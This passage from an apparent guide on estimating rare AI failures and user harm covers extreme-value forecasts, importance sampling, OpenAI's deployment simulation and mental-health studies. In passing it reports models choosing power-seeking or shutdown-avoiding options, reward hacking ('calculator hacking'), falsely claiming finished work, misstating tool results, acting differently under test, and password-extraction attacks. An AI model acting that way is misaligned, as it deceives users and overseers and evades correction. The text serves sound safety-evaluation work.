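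A developer needs far fewer tests to limit the possible number of failures when it examines one subject at a time, such as the 4 million replies a week about medicine doses for children. If the developer tests a million replies to a random sample of those questions and none is dangerous, the bound is again 3 per million, but now it applies to 4 million replies. That allows at most about 12 dangerous dose replies a week, whereas the same number of tests spread over all subjects allowed up to 30,000 failures. However, someone must first think of children's doses as a subject to test.

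### Extrapolating from the questions that nearly fail

Counting the failures in a test leaves out how likely each question was to get a bad reply. Two questions may both get a good reply, even if one would get a bad reply once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in 10 billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, uses this difference to forecast failures that didn't occur in the test.

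The method starts with the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's sampled reply to a given input shows a specified unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sampling many replies to that input and counting those that show the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, a program can calculate the probability directly from the model, which takes much less computation.

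The next step is to convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher probability always gives a higher score. A probability of 1 in a million has a score of about −2.6, 1 in 10,000 has −2.2, and 1 in 2 has 0.4. The purpose of this odd transformation is to make the top end of the scores fall on a straight line. For each of the ten highest scores, the tester works out what share of the questions score at least that high. With 1,000 questions, the shares run from 10 in 1,000 down to 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this share the survival. The tester plots its logarithm against the score and fits a line:

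log survival = aQ + b

Here *Q* is a score, and *a* is negative because fewer questions reach the higher scores. To forecast the worst of *n* questions, the tester looks for the score that only 1 question in *n* exceeds. Its survival is 1/n, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper's equation has a minus sign in front of *b*, which doesn't follow from the previous line.) Undoing the transformation then turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

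Suppose the developer of the invented assistant tests 1,000 questions about medicines. The worst one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth worst has 1 in a million. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. (A real fit would use all ten points.)

| Number of questions | Score that 1 question in *n* exceeds | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
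| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.82 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 questions would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Yet the worst of a million such questions is forecast to get a bad reply about 1 time in 15. The true rate could be higher still. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows by a short calculation that the worst of *n* questions exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time.

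The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to decide how high to build flood barriers. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the survival falls in a straight line. They expect this pattern in language models by analogy with how models improve during training. Because the analogy doesn't prove that the pattern holds, the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

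### How good are the forecasts?

In the main experiment, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 questions meant to extract harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the true values. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings.

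The average error was much larger, about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Many of those errors probably don't matter. The probabilities in the experiment ranged over dozens of orders of magnitude, and no developer needs to know whether the chance of a failure is 1 in 10³⁰ or 1 in 10³³.

Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so 72% of the time. The line's advantage was larger in forecasts of how many questions would exceed a given elicitation probability, where it was off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the bell curve by a factor of several thousand.

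Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can word the same information in many different ways. In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the team sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 questions and checked whether a telltale word appeared. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst question would produce that word in more than half of its replies. The team also tested which ordinary work instructions would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. There, forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but the questions were multiple choice.

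No deployment in the study was more than about 1,000 times as large as the test. A week of the invented assistant's replies is 10 million times as large as a test of 1,000 questions. Because the graph's scale is logarithmic, reaching that size takes only a little more extrapolation on it, as Jones and colleagues point out, but nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Either prediction can fail if the trend changes beyond the measured range. In summer, for example, many lakes have a warm upper layer and then turn cold within a few metres, and somebody who measured only the upper layer would miss the drop.

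Schwarzer and Niekum found that fitting a line to the ten highest scores of a random sample tends to give too high a forecast, for nearly any size of test and deployment that a developer would choose. Overestimating is the safer error, and this tendency fits the finding that only a third of the forecasts were too low. If high scores become rare faster than the line assumes, the overestimate is even larger. If they become rare more slowly, this partly offsets the overestimate.

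The forecast can be much too low when the test set contains no example of a rare and dangerous type of input. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a small language model that had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. They mixed a few specially optimised attacks into a large number of weaker ones, so that a small test would usually miss the optimised ones. In one illustration, they forecast that the worst of about 2,000 prompts would extract the password 35% of the time, but the worst prompt extracted it 93% of the time.

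For the assistant, the missing type might be conversations in which a parent switches languages in the middle of a question about a dose. If these account for only one reply in a million, a random test of 100,000 conversations will usually miss them. A better-fitting line wouldn't help, because the ten highest scores would all come from other kinds of conversation.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. When they trained only for that, models often became predictable by getting worse on many inputs, so the researchers blocked any training step that would raise a risk. With this restriction, the typical squared error for the worst prompt fell about 60-fold in the password game, and the model also leaked less. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the researchers had built the rare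 type of attack into the training. A developer could use this method for the parents who switch languages only if it already knew about them.

### Making failures more common and correcting for it

Extrapolation needs accurate estimates of how likely each individual question is to elicit the failure. These probabilities can be very small but not zero, and measuring them by sampling takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely reply to each. When it gave 10,000 sampled replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

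They reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester samples from a different model that produces the failure more often, and then gives each failure less weight to make up for this. The weight is the probability of that reply under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failing replies) / (number of replies sampled)

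Suppose a tester samples 500 replies from the altered model, and 100 of them are harmful. On average, the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce those replies, so each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. Together they add up to 0.05 failures in 500 replies, an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the tester had sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

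To make the altered model, Angell and colleagues collected examples of safe and unsafe text and calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on the two sets. Adding this difference while the model writes makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. They limited how much they added so that the altered model still wrote much like the original, because otherwise a few replies with huge weights would dominate the estimate. The results generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked to measure how often two models made things up or agreed too readily with users, though only on 20 leading questions for each.

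Their most worrying result is that rewording a harmful request often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to trick anyone. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply went from less than 1 in a million to almost 1 in 5 when the question was worded differently. A tester who measures one phrasing very precisely may therefore have a poor estimate for people who use other phrasings. For the painkiller question, the developer should sample many real phrasings and spend less effort on each.

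Importance sampling can also miss failures. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the altered model has to produce every kind of failure that the original can, and that building such a model usually takes knowledge the tester lacks. If the altered model becomes more willing to help with crimes but no more likely to confuse a child with an adult, the estimate for the painkiller mix-up will be no better than one from ordinary sampling. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which most outside researchers don't have. A second model has to judge which replies are harmful, and Angell and colleagues list its mistakes among the limits of their work. They tested small models, and only with single questions.

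Other researchers estimate the probability of rarer events in stages. Suppose 1 prompt in 10 produces a reply of over 1,000 words. The tester makes many small variations of those prompts, keeps the ones whose replies still exceed 1,000 words, and finds that 1 in 10 of those replies also exceeds 5,000. The chance of a reply that long is then 1 in 100, and further stages can be used to estimate much smaller probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this method to excessively long and repetitive replies, using as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But their prompts come from a mathematical construction, not from users, and they warn against treating the resulting probabilities as rates in real use.

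A related study, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), used 8 million replies to study outputs with an estimated probability of 1 in a hundred trillion. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments measured the readability, rather than the safety, of text from a model trained on simple stories.

### Replaying real conversations with the new model

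All of these calculations depend on having the right questions. A developer with an existing product has an excellent source, because it can take conversations that people had with the old version and see how the new one would have replied. This is deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it at OpenAI on four releases from the GPT-5 series. The procedure has five steps:

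1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for the model that grades them, then count how often each occurs. That rate is the forecast.
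5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, unsafe help with self-harm, made-up facts, and false claims to be working in the background. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they registered their hypotheses and forecasts publicly in advance. After the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

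Here are five of the categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
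| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The top row shows the method's best result, where the simulation predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. That is much more precise than an extreme-value forecast, but the failures involved are far more common.

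Developers often need to know only whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In the nine categories of forbidden content where both methods made predictions, there were 13 cases in which the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective forecasts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes that large.

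The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The team had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall, but the results did not support this. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. That comparison slightly favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do poorly where the change was large. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

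The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. This behavior appeared in GPT-5.1 and is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developer wanted. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 21 times as high. For the invented assistant, that would mean 3.5 million cases a week instead of the predicted 170,000. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

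The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Even when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates didn't match those in real use, so outdated conversations can't explain that mismatch. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, but only forecasts for later models will show whether this is enough.

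The sample also excluded conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, and traffic from OpenAI's own employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, other companies' software that uses the model, and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If the developer of the invented assistant made the same exclusions, its sample would miss the clinic that answers patients through its own software and every parent who attached a photograph of the medicine packet.

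Step 3, the audit, is the only part of these methods that looks for failures nobody has named. A retrospective test showed that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. The audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release found no new kinds, which is consistent with the prediction.

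The result is weaker than it sounds. The calculation assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and the only evidence for this is that it once detected a fairly common behaviour. Even if the assumption is right, a rate of 0.003% would mean almost 300,000 replies a week for the invented assistant. The rule of three would give a much smaller upper bound for 700,000 replies with no failures. But it applies to a specified failure that the tester always recognises, and an audit for unknown failures needs several examples to detect a pattern.

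Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. A practical advantage of real conversations is that models rarely seem to identify them as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

OpenAI developed this method, ran it on its own private data, graded the replies with its own model and reported the results, and nobody outside the company can check the counts. Registering the forecasts did make it harder to choose flattering results afterwards, and the team was open about its mistakes. One was a copying error that favoured the simulation over the forecast of no change. Another affected the comparison with the difficult prompts, and the team says the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation.

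Outsiders can make rougher estimates from public data. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. At least for ordinary chat, that is accurate enough for an auditor or regulator to notice if a developer's stated rate is ten times too low.

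### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on how rare the failure is and whether the assessor already suspects where it happens. This is a rough guide for the invented assistant:

| Failure rate | Replies affected each week | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Over 1 million | Grade a random sample of replies | The grader's mistakes |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000 | 50,000 to 1 million | Deployment simulation | Unrealistic conditions and missing traffic |
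| Rarer, in a known kind of conversation | Under 50,000 | Test that kind heavily, with importance sampling for the worst questions | Somebody has to suspect the right conversations |
| Rarer, with no known pattern | Under 50,000 | Extreme-value forecast | Often wrong by a factor of ten, and too low if the test misses a type of input |

The limit of 1 in 200,000 is OpenAI's figure for its experiments. A larger sample would lower the limit, but halving it would double the cost. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the methods by replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for how common those conversations are in real traffic. This is probably the best next step for most developers, since it keeps real users' questions and spends the money on the conversations most likely to reveal failures.

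If two methods can estimate the rate of the same failure, the assessor should use both. If a simulation gives 1 in 100,000 and an extreme-value forecast implies 1 in 10 million, at least one relies on a wrong assumption, and it is better to find out which before release. The register should record the range and the method as well as the best estimate, so that nobody later mistakes a forecast for an observed count.

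None of these methods covers attackers who adapt. They all estimate how often a failure occurs when inputs come from some fixed source, but an attacker searches for an input that works. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who change their questions in response to the model. For example, a strange sentence might switch off the assistant's caution about medicines, and only one user in a billion would type it by accident. Its estimated rate would correctly be close to zero, but if somebody posted it on a forum, 100,000 people could paste it in the same afternoon. Developers hire people to attack the model for this reason. Those people can show that such a sentence exists, but not how many users will find it.

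Replaying old conversations also can't measure failures in uses that don't exist yet. The invented assistant's old conversations contain no memories, so they can't show how often the new version will mistake a father's weight for his daughter's. The developer could write artificial histories, but the estimate would then depend on how well its staff imagined 500 million people's lives. A trial with 1% of users would be better, and would produce about 100 million replies in a week. If the developer could recognise every mix-up and found none, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 300 mix-ups a week after full release. That limit would apply to people who had used memory for a week. After a year, the assistant will have stored far more about each family, so the developer will need a new estimate.

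## Estimating the harm to people and who bears it

Only some bad replies lead to injury. In the fault tree for the painkiller mix-up, 1,000 wrong replies a week led to 50 toddlers getting an adult dose. Suppose 1 in 10 of those toddlers falls ill, or five a week. If one of the five would have had an adult dose even without the assistant, the assistant caused four of the illnesses. The failure rate gives only the number of wrong replies, and each of the other numbers needs its own evidence.

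Harm to mental health is harder to estimate than harm from a wrong medicine dose, because the damage can take months to appear and the same reply may comfort one person and harm another.

### From a reply to an injury

Suppose a man tells the invented assistant that his neighbours are spying on him through the walls, and it agrees that the noises are suspicious. Four links connect that reply to an injury:

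| Link | What the assessor has to find out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | How often the assistant confirms a delusion | Graded samples of conversations |
| Belief | Whether users become surer of the delusion than they would have been | Trials that measure beliefs before and after, interviews |
| Action | Whether they then stop taking medication, leave a job or confront a neighbour | Follow-up surveys, relatives' accounts, later conversations |
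| Harm | Whether more of them end up injured, in hospital or out of work | Health and employment records for users and a comparison group |

Developers have the most evidence for the first link and the least for the last, but even evidence for the first is easy to misread. In October 2025, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health and found that 92% of its replies followed the company's guidelines, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built such tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A reply can also fall short of a guideline without hurting anyone. The 8% failure rate therefore doesn't show how often people in a mental health emergency get a harmful reply.

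For the middle links, there is some evidence that people act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In another study it cites, though, few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for several of the links in real conversations. They used models at Anthropic to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They distinguished conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions from those with signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had drafted. About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs.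 Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The team also looked for these signs in conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing these rates by 0.076% wouldn't show how often severe potential led to distortion. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.018% would be 18,000 conversations daily.

Not all of those 18,000 are injuries, since sending an awkward message and regretting it would count. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because people who come to regret an action seldom return to the chat to mention it. Classifier errors could also make the figures too high or too low. The classifier was within one severity level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but this is a weak test. The scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always answered "mild" would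 be within one level on everything except the severe cases.

They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which supports the earlier worry about training on ratings. The beliefs most often at risk were about other people's minds, such as when an assistant tells a user that their partner is a narcissist. The partner may never have used the app, so the list of people the invented assistant could harm has to include more than its users.

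### How many users show signs of a crisis?

The best-known figures on distress among users are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies them to the invented assistant's 500 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Equivalent for 500 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 350,000 |
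| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 750,000 |

In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that small changes in measurement could alter them substantially. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users actually show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector finds 80% of them, which is 0.04% of all users, and wrongly flags 0.03% of everybody else. The measured share would be 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's estimate, but three in seven of the flagged users would have been flagged wrongly.

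Later updates have been about the assistant's behaviour. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests but gives no new figures for the share of users in distress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement in the assistant's behaviour, the first link in the chain, but an assessor can't tell from it how many users are in distress now or how many the older model had hurt.

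### Background rates and excess cases

The 2025 shares don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People also become psychotic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to AI, and some start talking to an assistant because they are already in distress. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that 18.1% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and that 40% of those received no treatment. In a separate survey, 13.1% of people aged 13 to 21 had asked generative AI for mental health advice. The two groups very likely overlap.

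A high share of distressed users might mean that the assistant harms people, that it attracts people who are already unwell, or that people tell it things they tell nobody else. To separate these explanations, the assessor needs the background rate, which is the share of the same people who would have been in the same state without the assistant. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give one. Ordinary health statistics are an awkward substitute because they typically count diagnoses or survey answers over a year, while OpenAI counted signs of distress in a week of messages.

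Deaths raise the same problem. According to Digital Trends, the Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, and people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. These associations don't establish that the chatbot caused each death. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 45,000 of the assistant's 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect, and many would have used it in their last week. If it raised the rate by 1%, 450 more would die each year, and nobody could distinguish them from the rest. Individual cases are more useful for understanding the chain of events, since a transcript records what the assistant replied and sometimes what the person did next.

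Epidemiologists express an effect of this kind as a risk difference:

risk difference = risk with the assistant − risk for the same people without it

excess cases = people exposed × risk difference

Nobody can observe the same people both with and without the assistant, so estimating its harm requires a comparison group. In an example with invented numbers, 20 million users talk to the assistant about serious distress over a year, and 2.1% of them need emergency psychiatric care, compared with 2.0% of similar people who don't use it. Multiplying the risk difference of 0.1 percentage points by 20 million users gives 20,000 excess cases.

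The result depends heavily on the comparison group. If 0.4% of the general population needs such care, an assessor who used that figure would get a difference of 1.7 points and 340,000 excess cases, even though nearly all of those people were unwell before they used the system.

The estimate also needs a range. If the data are consistent with any risk difference from −0.05 to 0.25 percentage points, the estimate should run from 10,000 fewer cases to 50,000 more. Even a precise estimate gives only the net effect. An excess of 20,000 cases could mean that the assistant harmed 20,000 people and helped nobody, or that it harmed 60,000 and kept 40,000 others out of hospital.

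Directly measuring a difference this small takes a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.1%, it would need about 315,000 people in each group. Most chatbot trials have one or two thousand people in total, so researchers measure scores for loneliness or attachment instead of hospital admissions. A change in such a score is evidence about an earlier step toward harm, and the assessor still has to estimate how often that step leads to a crisis.

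### What the studies have found

Four designs are available, and each leaves out something that another can supply:

| Design | What it compares | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People assigned by chance to different versions, or to none | Showing cause and effect | Usually small and short |
| Staggered rollout | People who get a feature now and people who get it later | Real use by very large groups | The comparison ends when everyone has the feature |
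| Cohort study | Heavier and lighter users, followed for months or years | Slow effects | People choose how much they use it, and many drop out |
| Analysis of conversation logs | Different kinds of conversation | Rare events | No non-users, and little about what happened afterwards |

The best-known trial comes from OpenAI and MIT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but spent less time with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

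In the study, participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. They adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for later events. For example, somebody whose relationship ended in the second week would probably both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

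The comparison between voice and text is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. For the same amount of use, voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users, an advantage that faded with heavy use. But the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for the amount of use can distort the comparison when the treatment itself changes that amount.

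*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with a better baseline. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to talk to it only once. By altering the model's internal activity, they made some versions act warm and seek a relationship with the user, and others act cold and formal. The warm versions increased users' sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but had no discernible effect on emotional health (an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a range from −0.05 to 0.05). Four weeks of use also brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

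This null result is informative because the range rules out a large average effect over a month. The range still allows a small effect, which could affect many people at population scale. If all 500 million users shifted by 0.05 standard deviations, about 1.4 million more would pass a cutoff set two standard deviations above the original average. In the trial's first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points. A developer that trains on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people like warmth in the long run.

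A newer trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is directly relevant to the planned memory feature. For five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot could draw on earlier sessions with one group and a survey-based profile of another, but had no prior information about the third. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot over the five days. Memory did not affect this increase or lead people to accept impossible suggestions more often. Exploratory analyses suggest that people with the memory version may have become more willing to accept plausible suggestions and increased their disclosure of personal details faster.

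People in the memory group and the group without personalisation ended the week less comfortable asking other humans for advice. That would be worrying if the chatbot caused it, but again the trial can't establish this because everyone in it used one. The trial was designed to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed one of 0.1. It also tested only five days of memories, whereas the assistant will have years of them.

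Cohort studies can follow people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, which would overstate the harm if people who felt better were more likely to leave, or understate it if people who felt worse were. Unhappiness may also have led people to keep their AI companions for longer.

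Other research has found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students assigned a wellness app had better well-being than students who weren't. But in another experiment, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI did. These findings are compatible because the studies compared the technology with different alternatives. An assistant could help someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody and harm someone who would otherwise have called a friend, so an assessor has to find out what people would do without it.

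Many of these studies involve people with an interest in the result. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic worked on three of the studies above. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial of a well-being app called Flourish. Two of its authors work for the company that makes the app and sit on the company's board, and a third holds shares in it. The authors who collected the data declared no conflicts. Such ties are a good reason to want independent replication, particularly of reassuring results, though they don't make a result wrong.

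For the invented assistant, the best design is probably a staggered rollout, like the one suggested earlier for tracking opinions and writing styles. A randomly chosen tenth of users could get memory in January and the rest in July. Because the groups are random, Christmas and exam season affect both equally, and even a small fraction of 500 million users is enough to detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.1%. But the developer doesn't know who went to hospital, so it would have to ask users for permission to link their accounts with health records, and people who are suspicious of their neighbours may be the least likely to agree.

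### Who bears the harm?

An average can hide a serious effect in a small group. Return to the 20 million users who talk about serious distress, again with invented numbers, and suppose that 2 million of them were already in crisis when they started:

| Group | People | Risk without the assistant | Risk with it | Excess cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis at the start | 2 million | 11% | 12% | +20,000 |
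| Everyone else | 18 million | 1% | 0.9% | −18,000 |
| All | 20 million | 2.00% | 2.01% | +2,000 |

A trial that reported only the last row would show practically no effect, even though the assistant sent 20,000 people in crisis to emergency care and kept 18,000 others out of it. Whether that exchange is acceptable is a separate question, which readers can consider only if they see the first two rows.

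Averages hide similar differences in real usage. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row. If the invented assistant had 30 million teenage users, 2% would be 600,000 teenagers whose use was far above the 15-minute average. Risk also varies by subject. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total, so a developer could lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers.

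An assessor can divide 500 million people in many ways, so it helps to have reasons for choosing a group. One reason is that the group differs somewhere in the chain of events that leads to harm. A person in a psychotic episode is less able to doubt a confident reply, and a 13-year-old may have no one else to ask at two in the morning. Another reason is that the group's risk is already high. If an assistant raises everyone's risk by a twentieth, that adds 0.55 points to a risk of 11% but only 0.05 points to a risk of 1%. Minors also deserve separate attention because they can't properly consent to the danger, and because there are many of them. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had got emotional support from a chatbot.

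The assessor should define the groups by facts from before people used the new version, such as age or an earlier diagnosis. Heavy use may itself be an effect of the version, so comparing heavy users of two versions may mean comparing different sorts of people. The assessor should also choose the groups before seeing any results. With 20 independent subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a "significant" effect even if the assistant has none. Fang and colleagues found that older participants became more dependent on ChatGPT and that women socialised less than men afterwards, and they rightly present these findings as leads for further research.

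Researchers need to recruit deliberately from small groups to measure effects on them. If a tenth of the participants in a trial of 1,000 are in crisis, each half of the trial will have about 50 of them, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Trials also tend to leave out the people most at risk. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial had an average age of 40, so neither result can safely be assumed to hold for lonely 14-year-olds.

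Safeguards for a subgroup also need separate tests. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tried more than a dozen test accounts in ChatGPT's teen version and found that alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders came late or never. OpenAI replied, according to the Korea Times, that the parental controls may not have been fully active during most of the testing because linking accounts can take hours. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts long enough for the controls to take effect. A test this small can't establish how often alerts fail, but its results are enough to show that the developer should measure the failure rate.

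A developer can't ethically assign people in these groups, such as those who are suicidal, to a version that it expects to harm them. It can test whether an added safeguard helps, for instance by having the assistant offer half of them a call with a trained counsellor in addition to its usual reply. It could also keep memory switched off for people who have recently shown signs of a crisis until trials with healthier volunteers have finished. Any trial that includes people in crisis needs a rule, written in advance, for when to stop early, and someone outside the memory team with the power to apply it.

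## Estimating what the list has missed

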